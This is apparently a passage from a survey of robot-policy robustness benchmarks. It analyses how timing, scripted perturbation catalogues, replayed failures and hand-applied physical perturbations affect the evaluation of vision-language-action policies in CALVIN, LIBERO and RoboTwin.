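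To check this, Pakdamansavoji counted an early-change success only if the robot had achieved it within the steps available to the rewound run. The gap for 3D Diffuser Actor shrank from 12.4 points to 1.3. UniVLA's gap was 4.3 points, and all the others were within 1.8 points of zero. This check came after the main results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. But the policy that the 360-step limit constrains most had the largest shortfall, which fits the explanation well.

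The flush run shows that old actions can be useful. X-VLA executes 20 actions between observations, and its queue of actions accounted for 4.7 of the 6.2 points by which it beat its rewound run. Nothing in the scene had moved, so the actions planned from the last clean image were still good. For FLOWER, MoDE and UniVLA, most of the benefit came from the arm's position and the policy's memory. Four other policies replan at every step and have no queue, but they also beat their rewound runs, by 4.0 to 8.1 points. Differences of a few points between policies mean little here, since three trained versions of MoDE differed by 3 to 4 points.

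There is only weak evidence that the queue does harm when a block moves, even though the old plan then leads to the wrong place. Discarding FLOWER's queue after physical changes recovered 2.3 of the 8.5 points it had lost, with an interval from −2.3 to +7.1. Most failures did not look like a robot reaching for the old position. After the target block moved, the gripper turned toward its new position within a few steps in both failed and successful runs. It passed close to the old position in similar shares of failures (27 of 150) and successes (61 of 463). When a run fails after a block moves, the problem usually seems to occur after the robot has changed direction.

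### Other moments, and the next instruction

Most changes so far came just before a grasp. In an exploratory test, Pakdamansavoji started sensor noise at each of the six moments in the table of rules, with 100 cases per moment and three policies. The policies lost 6 to 15 points when the noise began with the instruction, 4 to 10 when it began just before the grasp, and at most 3 when it began after contact. A laboratory that added noise only after the robot grasped the block could conclude that noise hardly affects these policies.

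When the target moved instead, FLOWER lost 6 to 9 points at every phase tested. The best moment to reveal a weakness therefore depends on the kind of change. These curves are only a rough guide, because the tasks differed between moments and a later start left less time under the noise. They also don't separate configuration from timing, since there was no early-change run for each case. The rule that triggers the change at the start of an instruction is still a useful reference point, because the robot, the policy and the remaining steps are then the same as in an early-change run.

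The third run also helps explain why policies that cope with a change do worse on the next instruction. Where the robot completed the affected instruction in all three runs, it completed the next one in 85.5% of undisturbed runs, 78.0% of runs with an early change and 77.5% of runs with a mid-task change.

Most of this loss therefore seems to come from the change persisting, regardless of when it arrived. Physical changes that arrived mid-task had a small extra loss of 2.2 points (interval 0.3 to 4.0). Failure also remained more likely further down the chain, with odds 1.95 times as high as without the change on the next instruction and 1.67 times as high on each later one. These odds include only runs that completed the affected instruction, and those runs may have left the robot and objects in different places.

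### A camera shift before the first action

In LIBERO-MAX, Zhang and colleagues tested the timing of one kind of change, a camera shift. They ran three policies on all 1,000 camera cases with the original view, with the camera shifted before the policy's first image, and with the same shift made mid-task.

| Policy | Original view | Shifted from the start | Shifted mid-task | Timing effect (points) |
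|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% | +11.1 |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% | +4.0 |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% | +3.8 |

All three did better when the shift came later, which agrees with the perceptual result from CALVIN-MAX. The runs with the early shift share no history with the others. This matters less in a benchmark with single instructions, because the runs have no earlier instruction to share. An early change at the first instruction of a CALVIN chain has the same design. The timing effect is again a net result.

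X-VLA's 1.3% success rate leaves little room to measure a timing effect, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a quarter of the camera shift. X-VLA succeeded in 36.0% of cases with the early shift and 51.7% with the mid-task shift, which raised the timing effect to 15.7 points. The effect was largest at half the original shift. A timing effect measured at one perturbation strength may not apply at another, especially when a policy fails in almost every case.

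After the early shift, X-VLA often couldn't find its way to the object from the new view, while HiMem-WAM usually got there and failed later. X-VLA solved 106 cases with the original view and with the mid-task shift, but not with the early one. In 74 of these, its gripper never came within 18 cm of the object after the early shift. The same happened in only 2 of the 59 such cases for HiMem-WAM.

Across the three policies, 84 cases succeeded with the original view and with the early shift but failed with the mid-task shift. In all 84, the policy received a new image after the shift. In 13 of them, it had no old actions left to execute, so outdated actions can't explain those failures. Some of the 84 may have been borderline attempts rather than failures to adapt.

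### How often the policy looks again

A policy can't respond to a change until the robot has executed the actions left over from the policy's last prediction. In CALVIN-MAX, X-VLA sometimes finished the instruction before its next image was due, so it received no image of the change during that instruction.

Taking images more often did not help every policy cope with a change. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of actions between images for four policies on 800 pairs. In all 18 combinations of policy and interval, success was 11.1 to 23.0 points lower after a change than without one. X-VLA and π0.5 did better with longer intervals, even after a change, while GR00T N1.7 did best with 12 actions between images and Fast-WAM with 8.

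For X-VLA and GR00T N1.7, the number of predicted actions changed together with the interval between observations, so the test can't show which of the two mattered. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* avoids this by keeping the prediction length fixed. Across five policies and five kinds of mid-task change, average success was 21.6% when the robot executed the whole chunk of predicted actions before observing again, 24.1% when it executed half, and 19.2% when it executed an eighth. FastWAM and Cosmos Policy did better with shorter intervals, while Anchor-Align did better with longer ones. The results don't include undisturbed runs at each interval, so part of the pattern could reflect how well each policy works at that interval even without a mid-task change.

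Both tests suggest that observing more often doesn't reliably solve the problem. A policy can observe a moved object promptly and still be unable to continue the task. Timing comparisons should keep each policy's observation interval fixed and report how many actions planned before the change were executed after it.

### Beforehand or mid-task in LIBERO-Pro2.0

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* seems to contradict the finding that timing makes little difference when an object moves. In its tests, the policy LingBot-VA did much worse when the receptacle moved mid-task than when it started in a new place. The benchmark publishes scores for 17 policies on four groups of tasks, so readers can check whether this gap is typical. The averages below give each group equal weight.

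| What moves | LingBot-VA: beforehand → mid-task | Average of 17 policies: beforehand → mid-task | Policies that did better mid-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptacle | 56.7% → 29.2% | 32.4% → 28.7% | 8 |
| Target | 60.4% → 52.5% | 39.3% → 19.0% | 0 |
| Camera | 6.3% → 60.8% | 19.4% → 43.7% | 16 |

For the receptacle, the apparent conflict largely disappears without one group of tasks, LIBERO-Object, where LingBot-VA's success fell from 95.0% to 0.0%. In the other groups, LingBot-VA succeeded in 43.9% of rollouts with the early change and 38.9% with the mid-task change. LIBERO-Object contains only two evaluation tasks, both of which involve putting something in a basket. π0.5 still succeeded 86.7% of the time after the basket moved, so the tasks remained possible. Across all four groups, π0.5 did better with the mid-task change, succeeding about 78% of the time against 64% with the early change.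 The 17 policies split almost evenly, so LingBot-VA's result looks like a particular weakness in two tasks.

In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the early change is in place before the robot grasps anything, and the mid-task change comes after the grasp. In CALVIN-MAX, the robot usually already holds the block when an instruction to place or stack it begins, so both changes come after the grasp. Comparing early and mid-task results therefore includes the new layout's effect on the grasp itself in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, but mostly not in CALVIN-MAX.

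The camera results agree with those from the other two benchmarks. The size of the gap is hard to interpret, though, because the early camera change lasts for the whole rollout, while some of the mid-task changes are temporary.

The results of *LIBERO-Pro2.0* and CALVIN-MAX conflict mainly on whether it matters when the target moves. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, all 17 policies did worse when the target moved mid-task, by an average of 20 points. In CALVIN-MAX, the timing effect for a moved target was between −2.3 and +1.7 points for every policy. Versions of four policies (X-VLA, π0.5, UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT) appear in both benchmarks, and in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* they lost 10 to 31 points when the target moved late.

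Unshared histories don't explain such a consistent gap well, because random variation shouldn't push all 17 policies in the same direction. Phase doesn't explain it well either, because both benchmarks move the target during the approach or just before the grasp.

The size of the change is a better candidate explanation. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* sets the size and direction of each change separately for each task, so the mid-task moves may have been larger or more awkward. Size may also affect how much timing matters. In a small exploratory test in CALVIN-MAX, meeting the change mid-task made no difference to FLOWER when the block moved 6 cm, but lowered its score by 10 points when the block moved 12 cm. MoDE did not show this pattern.

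It is also possible that late moves really are harder in the LIBERO tasks, for instance because their layout leaves less room to correct a reach. LIBERO-MAX can't settle this because it tested early changes only for the camera. Putting the target in the same new position in early-change and late-change runs of the same LIBERO tasks would answer the question.

### What a timing protocol should fix

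The trigger rule has to be exact enough for another laboratory to program. A distance rule, for example, has to specify the radius, the two points between which distance is measured, and what happens if the gripper starts inside the radius or never reaches it. Distance to the object is a reasonable default because it tracks the robot's progress better than a clock does, but the record should include the step at which the change happened and the number of steps left.

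A protocol should at least test changes early in the approach, just before the grasp and after it, using the same tasks each time so that differences in difficulty aren't mistaken for effects of timing. If resources allow testing at only one moment, the report should limit its conclusion to that phase.

Each case also needs a run in which the change is present from the start and the final positions match those in the mid-task run. Without it, a loss after a mid-task change can't be attributed to timing. In CALVIN-MAX, this takes one extra run per case, because all cases on the same chain share one undisturbed run. A push on the arm or a dropped block has no exact equivalent at the start of a task, so comparing these events across several phases of the task is more informative than creating an artificial early version.

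## Scripted event catalogues and replayed failures

A trigger rule determines when a change happens, but a laboratory also has to choose which changes to test. It can script them in advance, like every change described so far, or it can let policies attempt tasks, record the states in which they go wrong, and start later tests from those states.

Scripts let a laboratory vary one property at a time and test events that are rare in ordinary runs, such as somebody knocking the camera. Recorded failures include events that few people would think to script, such as a robot reaching for cream cheese and picking up a bowl instead. Any number of policies can also restart from the same recorded state, which avoids a problem with the earlier tests, where policies often produce different scenes before the change occurs.

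### The catalogue in LIBERO-Pro2.0

*LIBERO-Pro2.0*, released in October 2026, has 20 types of mid-task change and 22 types of static shift. Pairing each type with each of LIBERO's 40 tasks gives 1,680 pairings, and its team kept the 1,648 that made sense. Most of these are for training, and the team collected 39,390 demonstrations on them. The comparison of 17 policies used only 335 of the 1,648 pairings, drawn from eight tasks.

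The mid-task changes fall into six groups. The averages in this table are calculated from the published scores of the 17 policies, which succeeded in 89% of undisturbed rollouts.

| Group | Types | Examples | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | 6 | The target or receptacle moves; an obstacle blocks the path | 43% |
| Robot | 3 | A grasp fails; a carried object drops; the arm is suddenly in another pose | 58% |
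| Environment | 3 | The camera moves or cuts out; the lighting changes | 63% |
| Observation | 4 | Images freeze or arrive late | 78% |
| Execution | 3 | The robot repeats an old action | 79% |
| Language | 1 | New wording for the same instruction | 89% |

The policies lose 26.5 points on average, with losses ranging from 16.7 for LingBot-VA to 32.5 for OpenVLA-OFT. This average weights all 20 types of change equally, and six of them belong to the hardest group. If each group had equal weight instead, the average loss would be about 21 points. Neither weighting reflects how often these events happen to a robot at work, which the benchmark doesn't try to estimate. The scores for each type are therefore more useful than the average, especially when comparing this catalogue with another.

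Some perturbation types always occur in the same phase of the task, such as a path obstacle that appears while the robot carries the object. For camera faults and late images, the starting phase varies by case.

Events also differ in how long they last. A moved target normally stays in its new position, a camera that cuts out comes back after a set period, and the arm jumps to a new pose only once. The scene isn't reset when the camera comes back, so the robot continues from wherever it is by then. "Camera motion" can mean either a brief shake or a permanent offset.

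Setting the size of each change task by task makes sense, because a move that is harmless on an empty table might push an object into a cabinet on a crowded one. But a low score may then simply reflect a large change. The catalogue also leaves out objects tipping over as they move and changes in their weight or friction.

### Six rounds of review

The team reviewed all 1,648 instances six times. In each round, the policy π0.5 attempted every instance twice, which produced about 3,296 videos. Reviewers checked that the change happened at the right moment, that the instruction still made sense and that the robot still had a feasible path. They also checked execution logs for faults that videos don't show clearly, such as delayed commands. They either corrected and reran faulty instances or removed them.

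Over six rounds this came to 19,776 rollouts and more than 82 hours of video, or about 15 seconds per rollout. This is far larger than Pakdamansavoji's audit of CALVIN-MAX, which covered 400 cases with a single rater. But like that audit, it covers only one policy, so it can't establish that a clumsier policy could still do the task.

The scores sometimes help to show whether a perturbed task was possible. When an object occupied the receptacle in the two LIBERO-Object tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded every time and the other 16 policies never did. Unless the change failed to trigger for LingBot-VA, the tasks were possible and the other policies couldn't do them. A count of the cases in which the change actually occurred, reported for each policy, would remove the doubt.

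### Ways to make a robot lose an object

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* imposes the outcome of an accident instead of simulating its cause. To make a grasp fail, the simulator holds the gripper open during the first attempt until the gripper has backed away by about 7 cm or a time window ends. To make the robot drop an object, it moves the object directly from the gripper to a spot within reach, without simulating a fall. To displace the arm, it changes the joint angles in one step, without applying a force.

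This ensures that the object always ends up where the robot can pick it up again, whereas a real fall might send it rolling off the table. But it also creates a transition that can't happen in the physical world, in which the object leaves a closed gripper and appears elsewhere.

The benchmark in *ReViP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes five tasks in which a robot drops butter, cheese, a bottle, a carton or a bowl. Once the gripper has been closing for a fixed length of time, the simulator forces it open. The policy then has 30 to 50 extra steps to find the object and pick it up again. The policy π0 succeeded in 37.6% of these rollouts, and a modified version that also receives a vision-language model's description of how the task is going succeeded in 62.4%.

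The same rule triggers the drop for every policy, but the resulting disturbance can differ, although Li and colleagues describe it as identical. A policy that closes its gripper on empty air for long enough also sets off the "drop", and policies that grasp an object at different points will drop it in different places. The team also ran a physical version with a cup, in which the robot's gripper opened on command early in the move to the box. π0 succeeded in 8 of 10 trials without the drop and 4 of 10 with it, while the modified version succeeded in all 10 without it and 8 of 10 with it.

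### Two results that need checking

The most striking scores in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* come from combined changes. One static shift changes a container's opening and the position from which an object must be inserted. Five policies succeeded in 70% to 88% of rollouts with this shift alone, and in 87% to 99% with a new object color alone. With both changes, no policy succeeded in more than 13%. Scores were equally low when the shift was combined with a mid-task fault that desynchronizes the arm and gripper.

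These scores are poor evidence for the team's conclusion that robustness to single changes doesn't reliably carry over to combinations, though the conclusion may be true. Five quite different policies all scored between 9% and 13%. The evaluation has eight tasks, so they would score about 12.5% if one task still worked and the other seven had become impossible, or if the success rule no longer recognized a success in those seven. It is hard to see why else a new color would lower every policy's score by at least 57 points.

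By contrast, another combination had surprisingly high success rates. The five policies succeeded in roughly 20% of rollouts when an object occupied the receptacle, but in 60% to 81% when the team also displaced the robot's arm. An extra disturbance shouldn't make a blocked receptacle easier to use, so the combined run probably didn't block it in the same way. Such errors are more likely because the 1,648 reviewed instances contain only single changes. Reporting results for each task and checking that both changes took place would show whether the policies or the test scenes are responsible.

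The second result concerns help after a mid-task change. The team compared three interventions with letting the policy continue as usual:

- Reset returns the arm to its pose before the change.
- Retry replays actions from an undisturbed run.
- Hold pauses execution.

Reset made almost no difference to four of the five policies, and Retry lowered average success for all five. Hold appeared to work well, raising average success by 18.9 to 28.1 points for four policies and bringing them close to their undisturbed scores.

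The definition of Hold leaves open, though, whether the change is still in place when the policy resumes. The scores suggest that it often isn't. After the target moved, Cosmos Policy succeeded in 21.7% of ordinary rollouts and 98.1% of rollouts with Hold, although waiting can't bring a moved object back. The Retry runs show the effect of a lasting move. Replayed actions don't depend on camera input, and for Cosmos Policy they succeeded in 99.4% of rollouts when only the camera moved and 0% when the target moved.

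Under Hold, each policy also has exactly the same score for ten types of change, from camera motion to a reworded instruction, as would be expected if those changes had no effect on the run. Hold would then be close to a null control with a pause, and the "gain" would measure a return to normal conditions. OpenVLA-OFT, the only policy that got worse, fits this reading. It scored 48.8% under Hold for those ten types and 48.1% when the team temporarily froze its images without making any change, so the pause itself may have harmed it.

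### Restarting from recorded failures

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboRecover*, turned failures into 2,000 test scenarios. The benchmark dates from September 2026. Half of its scenarios use LIBERO, and the other half use RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for robots with two arms. On each platform, 800 scenarios are for training and 200 for testing. The team constructs a scenario as follows:

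1. The simulator records every action of a run that goes wrong.
2. Three annotators watch the run and mark the recovery point, at which the robot has gone wrong in a lasting way. If the policy later corrects the error by itself, they discard the candidate.
3. Four reference policies each try five times to finish the task from that point. The scenario stays in the benchmark if between 2 and 18 of the 20 trials succeed.
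4. The simulator replays the recorded actions from the start of the task. The gripper and the objects have to end up within 2 mm of their original positions. The camera images also have to match, with an average score above 0.99 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

To test a new policy, the simulator replays the same actions and hands control to the policy at the recovery point. The policy receives the original instruction and the full number of steps for the task.

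The 2 mm tolerance is a fifth of the drift that Pakdamansavoji found after restoring saved states in CALVIN, and 97.3% of the scenarios that reached this check passed it. The third step also ensures that at least two trials have succeeded from every scenario, so a failure can't mean that the task was impossible. Those successes are better evidence that the task is possible than a reviewer's judgement from a video.

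The choice of recovery point, where the test begins, is less well supported. The annotators also labelled task phase and error type, agreeing on 92% of phases and 83% of errors before the majority vote, but these figures don't cover the recovery point. Its placement matters, because π0.5 recovered in 64.4% of LIBERO trials from the marked points and in 74.0% when it started 30 steps earlier.

All six policies did worse from recovery points than from the normal start. Unitree's UnifoLM had the highest success rate from the normal start in LIBERO, 98.83%, but recovered in only 48.00% of trials. π0.5 succeeded less often from the normal start, at 94.17%, but had the highest recovery rate, 64.40%.

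The RoboTwin scenarios all come from policies' own failures. Policies fail too rarely on LIBERO to supply all 200 of its test scenarios this way, so only 42 come from natural failures. Another 127 come from runs in which the team added random errors to the robot's movements during the first 150 steps. For the remaining 31, human operators steered the simulated robot into difficulty by remote control, then completed the task to prove that it was possible.

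### Saved states and levels of difficulty

*LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,178 scenarios collected from LIBERO runs by six kinds of policy, without any injected errors. A vision-language model identified the time of the first failure in each video and sorted the failures into four levels by what the robot would have to do next. People experienced in operating robots remotely reviewed its labels. The averages here come from the published scores of six policies and weight four groups of tasks equally.

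| Level | What recovery takes | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeating the action, such as a missed grasp | 33% |
| 2 | Changing the action, for instance because the object has shifted slightly | 22% |
| 3 | Restoring the object first, such as a bowl that has been knocked away | 14% |
| 4 | Restoring something else first, such as moving a bowl that blocks the way to a bottle | 3% |

The decline across the levels is plausible and appears in every policy's average. Differences between individual policies call for more caution, because π0 and OpenVLA-OFT have the same nonzero score, to a tenth of a point, in six of their 16 combinations of level and task group, which would be a strange coincidence for two separate policies.

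The near-zero scores at level 4 could also mean that those tasks were no longer possible. Human operators completed tasks from 413 recorded failures, but Liu and colleagues used these for training and excluded them from the test set. For the test scenarios, the evidence that recovery was possible is the reviewers' judgement.

Each trial starts from an altered version of a recorded failure. After the simulator loads the saved state, the program shifts every loose object by up to 2 cm in a random direction and forces the gripper open in half of the trials and closed in the other half. A fixed random seed makes these alterations repeatable. They test whether a policy can handle a range of similar situations, but opening the gripper can release an object that the robot was holding, and a shifted bowl can end up touching a bottle. The label and the review apply to the original failure, and the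 altered state may pose a different problem.

FRBench, which Liufu and colleagues introduced in 2026 with the policy RePO-VLA, combines scripted events with the replay benchmarks' focus on recovery. Li and colleagues describe it in *RoboRecover* as a test of recovery from physical errors that the experimenter defines in advance. Because the errors are scripted, it is closer to the dropped objects in *ReViP* than to a collection of natural failures.

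### How the selection shapes the score

A replay benchmark can reproduce each state to the millimetre and still give a misleading average, because somebody had to choose the states.

RoboRecover's filter removes errors that nearly all or hardly any of the reference policies can correct, so the remaining scenarios are bound to produce middling scores. In LIBERO, the four reference policies, which are also among the six tested, recovered in 49% of test trials on average, close to the midpoint of the permitted range of 10% to 90%. UnifoLM's fall from 98.83% to 48.00% is therefore partly due to the filter. It doesn't mean that UnifoLM fails to recover from half of its mistakes in ordinary use, where small, easily corrected errors may be common. Selecting scenarios by their outcomes is a reasonable way to distinguish between policies, but the resulting absolute rates are not very informative.

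Which policy produced the failures matters even more. In RoboTwin, the failures came from four of the six tested policies. Each of these four recovered in only 15% to 20% of trials on its own failures, while the other policies recovered in 32% to 70%. The best of the other policies for each group of failures, picked after the results were known, reached 58% to 70%.

This is partly how the selection works, since a state enters the collection because a particular policy failed there. It puts the four source policies at a disadvantage against the two that contributed no failures, Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA. The published results make it possible to calculate each source policy's score without its own failures:

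| Source policy | Own failures among the 200 | Recovery on own failures | Recovery on all 200 | Recovery without own failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 83 | 17.3% | 33.0% | 44.2% |
| π0.5 | 56 | 15.2% | 32.6% | 39.4% |
| LingBot-VLA | 37 | 19.8% | 43.2% | 48.5% |
| X-VLA | 24 | 17.8% | 49.8% | 54.2% |

SmolVLA supplied the most failures and gains the most when they are left out. On all 200 scenarios, Fast-WAM recovered in 49.3% of trials, 16 points more than SmolVLA. On the 117 scenarios that did not come from SmolVLA, SmolVLA recovered in 44.2% of trials and Fast-WAM in 40.7%. That 3.5-point lead could easily be chance, but the 16-point gap has disappeared. A laboratory that had collected failures from Fast-WAM instead might well have published the opposite ranking.

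The pattern is less clear in LIBERO, where each source supplied only 5 to 16 natural test failures. π0 and π0.5 did badly on their own failures there too, but UnifoLM recovered from 72% of its own, based on five scenarios. LIBERO-Recover also compares some of the kinds of policy that supplied its failures, but the same correction isn't possible because the results are grouped by task and level.

A replay benchmark could draw equal numbers of failures from every policy it compares, or only from policies outside the comparison. In either case, it should publish results separately for each source policy's failures. A policy released later will have contributed no failures, so its overall score isn't directly comparable with those of the source policies.

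### Starting without a history

A policy that takes over at a recovery point was not running during the events that led there. In RoboRecover, its record of images and actions begins at the handover, and it gets the full number of steps. In CALVIN-MAX, a policy keeps its memory and queued actions but has only the remaining steps.

This gives a clean start to a policy that has been repeating the same failed grasp, but it erases information from one that needs to remember which objects it has already moved. Even with a clean start, the source policies in RoboTwin failed in at least 80% of trials on their own failures. Outdated memory and a lack of time therefore can't be the main reasons, and the states themselves must be hard for those policies.

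Liu and colleagues tested whether giving policies earlier images helps them recover. Training on human demonstrations of recovery, without earlier images, raised OpenVLA-OFT's recovery rate, averaged over the four groups of tasks, from 23.0% to 25.4%, and GR00T N1.5's from 17.8% to 21.2%. Adding earlier images to this training raised OpenVLA-OFT's rate by another 1.4 points, to 26.8%, but lowered GR00T N1.5's by 2.3 points, to 18.9%. It is unclear which earlier images the policies received, because the main text describes the first image of the task and the appendix describes the eight preceding images.

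LingBot-VA's results are a more striking hint that history matters. It had the best average under mid-task changes in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, 81.8%, but succeeded in only about 1% of rollouts when the program took a carried object out of its gripper, compared with about 66% for π0.5. In RoboRecover, a version of LingBot-VA trained for RoboTwin recovered in 62.5% of the 24 scenarios where the robot had lost its grip or some earlier progress during the approach, more than any of the other five policies.

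Differences in tasks and training could explain the contrast. But the injected outcome may also matter, because LingBot-VA is a world-action model and an object that jumps out of a closed gripper contradicts any sensible prediction of what happens next. In RoboRecover, the model starts afresh and receives no observations of the loss. Letting the object fall naturally in the same LIBERO tasks, once with the policy's memory intact and once with it cleared, would show whether the injected outcome explains the contrast.

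### Whether the two approaches agree

Four kinds of policy have scores for the static shifts in LIBERO-Plus, for scripted mid-task changes and for replayed failures in LIBERO:

| Policy | Static shifts (LIBERO-Plus) | Scripted mid-task changes (LIBERO-Pro2.0) | Replayed failures (RoboRecover) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 85.7% | 73.8% | 64.4% |
| Cosmos Policy | 82.2% | 72.2% | 52.1% |
| Fast-WAM | 51.5% | 70.1% | 54.0% |
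| π0 | 53.6% | 35.3% | 37.8% |

In both the scripted and the replayed tests, π0.5 ranked first and π0 last, with Cosmos Policy and Fast-WAM close together in between. Under static shifts, Fast-WAM ranked last, about 30 points behind Cosmos Policy. This suggests that the two kinds of mid-task test measure something in common that static tests miss, but four policies are too few to establish it. LIBERO-Pro2.0 and RoboRecover also used different trained versions of at least π0, which solved 64% of undisturbed rollouts in the former and 85% in the latter.

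Even if the rankings agree, the two approaches cover different events. In 123 of the 200 RoboTwin test scenarios, the robot was poorly positioned relative to an object. Only six involved a scene that had changed so much that the robot's earlier plan no longer suited it. Natural failures are mostly the robot's own mistakes, so they are a poor substitute for scripted tests of what happens when people move things or bump into the camera.

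Another weakness of scripts is that developers can train for them. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* trained π0.5 on a mixture that included 800 demonstrations of ten scripted changes, then tested it on other tasks. Its success with path obstacles rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. Some of that gain is presumably a real ability to go around obstacles, but the test used the same type of obstacle as the training. A report on a scripted test should therefore state whether the policy was trained on the same catalogue.

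Liu and colleagues found that training on recorded failures improved recovery in their benchmark but barely changed success from the normal start, which went from 86.5% to 87.2% for GR00T N1.5 and from 97.1% to 96.6% for OpenVLA-OFT. OpenVLA-OFT had few failures left to correct, but GR00T N1.5 still failed in more than one rollout in eight. A better score on replayed failures therefore does not yet show that a robot will recover more often when its own attempts go wrong.

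## Perturbations applied by hand or by machine in physical trials

In a physical trial, a person or a machine has to reach into the scene and move a block while the robot is working, whereas a simulator can move it by changing a few numbers. Typically, an experimenter sets out the objects, starts the policy and waits for a certain stage of the task. The experimenter then slides an object, pushes the arm or rearranges the scene, and records whether the robot still succeeds. The timing and the movement can vary between trials, and published studies rarely report by how much.

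### From demonstrations to counted trials

Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, gave a well-known early demonstration. Their robot arm had to push a T-shaped block into a target area and then move out of the way. In an episode separate from the scored trials, they disturbed it in three ways:

- Someone waved a hand in front of a camera for 3 seconds. The robot's movements became slightly jittery, but it stayed on course.
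- The team shifted the block while the robot was making fine adjustments. The robot pushed it back from the opposite side.
- The team moved the block after the robot had finished pushing and was leaving. The robot turned around and corrected the position, which nobody had shown it how to do.

Chi and colleagues moved a block during one task and, in another, moved pizza dough by hand while a robot poured and spread sauce on it. These demonstrations showed that a learned policy could recover from such changes, but not how often, because the researchers reported no success count and no distance or direction for the block's movements.

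More recent studies report trial counts. In *HiFun*, Huang, Huai and colleagues (2026) trained robots with multi-fingered hands on six tasks, such as tightening a screw with a power drill. They ran 20 perturbation trials per task, and the robots succeeded in 116 of the 120 (96.7%). The success rate in ordinary trials was 98.3%, so the perturbations seem to have made almost no difference.

The perturbation trials randomized object positions in all six tasks, as the ordinary trials did. Only the tasks that need precise alignment included displacements during the approach, and in one task the team re-tightened the part of the drill that the robot had to loosen. Huang and colleagues don't say how many of the 20 trials included a change made mid-task. If only a few did, the high success rate is weak evidence of mid-task robustness.

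Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Familiar Future*, tested a recovery method for policies that predict images of the future and act to bring them about. After a perturbation, the method steers the policy toward an image the policy predicted before the task began. The team shifted either the gripper or the target object in 90 physical trials, and the robot succeeded in 55 of them.

The simulated version of this test is well specified. The gripper moves by 4 to 10 cm or the object by 1 to 6 cm, and every method is tested with the same change at the same moment. For the physical trials, Shin and colleagues say only that the object stayed visible and within reach. It isn't clear whether a person pushed the gripper aside or the software moved it.

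A version of the method tuned only in simulation succeeded in 50 of the 90 trials, five fewer than the version tuned on the physical robot. Those five extra successes could be due to slightly gentler shifts or to chance.

Shin and colleagues also excluded trials in which the object left the robot's reach, was mostly hidden or ended up in a state that the policy's skills couldn't fix. This is fair if the experimenter pushed the object too far. But if the robot knocked it away after the shift, the exclusion would remove a real failure. Reporting the number of exclusions for each method, with reasons, would show whether they affected the results.

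Johnson, Alessi and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot Whole-Body Manipulation with a Large-Scale Soft Robotic Torso*, built a robot that lifts large boxes by hugging them with two soft, air-powered arms. They compared perturbed with unperturbed outcomes only in simulation, where a downward force of 100 N, alternating one second on and one second off, acted on each of 1,000 boxes. The learned policy's successes fell from 941 to 850. Successes with a fixed sequence of arm movements, which can't react to anything, fell from 931 to 822.

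The learned policy therefore lost 91 successes and the fixed sequence lost 109. Most of the grasps that survived the force would have survived it without any reaction from the robot. If experimenters had physically tested only the learned policy, they could easily have attributed that robustness to it. They can avoid this mistake with little effort by also testing a controller that can't react.

On the physical robot, the learned policy succeeded in 22 of 25 undisturbed lifts. Johnson and colleagues applied a perturbation by hand in a single demonstration. They knocked a box out of the robot's grasp and pushed it farther away, and the robot picked it up again. The policy received each box's position from a motion tracker on the box, so the equipment could already measure how far and how fast the box moved, but the team doesn't report either figure.

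In *A Biophysically Detailed C. elegans Circuit as a Task-Agnostic Dynamical Core*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe some of the changes in their cup-pushing experiment more fully than others. Two are clear enough to copy, at least roughly: they turned off three lights and replaced the background with a green cloth. A third was "displacing the task objects", but they do not give the distance or say whether they moved the objects before or during the attempt. The three policies succeeded in 15, 9 and 6 of 20 trials with displaced objects, compared with 18, 16 and 14 without. The gaps between the policies could be quite different at another distance.

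The table shows what each study states about the objects or grippers that it moved in physical trials.

| Study | Timing | Size | Direction | Who or what applied the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues | Stage of the task | Not stated | Not stated | The team; by hand for the dough |
| Huang and colleagues | During the approach, in some tasks | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
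| Shin and colleagues | Not stated | Limited, but no distance | Not stated | Not stated |
| Johnson and colleagues | After a completed lift | Not stated | Farther away | The team, by hand |
| Qian and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

None of the five gives a distance, so a second laboratory couldn't reproduce any of these movements, even with the same robot and policy.

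### How human perturbers vary

Timing is probably the hardest thing for a person to get right. Suppose someone wants to move a block when the gripper is 6 cm away, as in CALVIN-MAX. If we assume, for illustration, that the gripper travels at 0.2 m/s and the person acts 0.3 seconds late, the gripper covers 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 m, or 6 cm, during the delay. It has already reached the block, so the trial tests a change during the grasp instead of before it.

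The person could compensate for a constant delay of 0.3 seconds by starting earlier, but if the delay varied between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds, the gripper's position at the moment of the change would still vary by 4 cm. A slow policy also gets more warning than a fast one, even if the person behaves identically, because a gripper moving at 0.1 m/s covers only 3 cm in 0.3 seconds. Real grippers often slow down before a grasp, which would make these errors smaller.

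Distance and direction vary too. Someone who intends to move a block 10 cm might move it 8 or 12, and might turn it slightly. Such an error can make the task easier if it is toward the gripper, or harder if it is away from it. Speed also matters, because the policy may get several images of the moving block during a slow push but none during a quick one. The effect of pushing the robot's arm depends on the force and duration of the push, and people can't judge either precisely.

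People can also change their behaviour during a session as they get tired or learn which changes the robot handles well. Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *RoboChallenge*, observed something similar among people who set out objects before each attempt. RoboChallenge is an online service that lets other groups test their policies on its robots. The team compared three kinds of tester on two tasks:

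- Experienced testers had collected the training demonstrations and tried to reproduce the same range of positions.
- Newcomers had only read the task instructions. Their results were less stable.
- The policies' developers tried to get the best results they could, and their success rates were higher.

The developers watched which positions worked and used this to choose later ones, although their choices looked random. They were trying to raise the score, so the experiment shows how much a tester can influence the result, but not how much bias testers introduce by accident. A person who perturbs the robot mid-task has even more influence, because they also choose when to do it.

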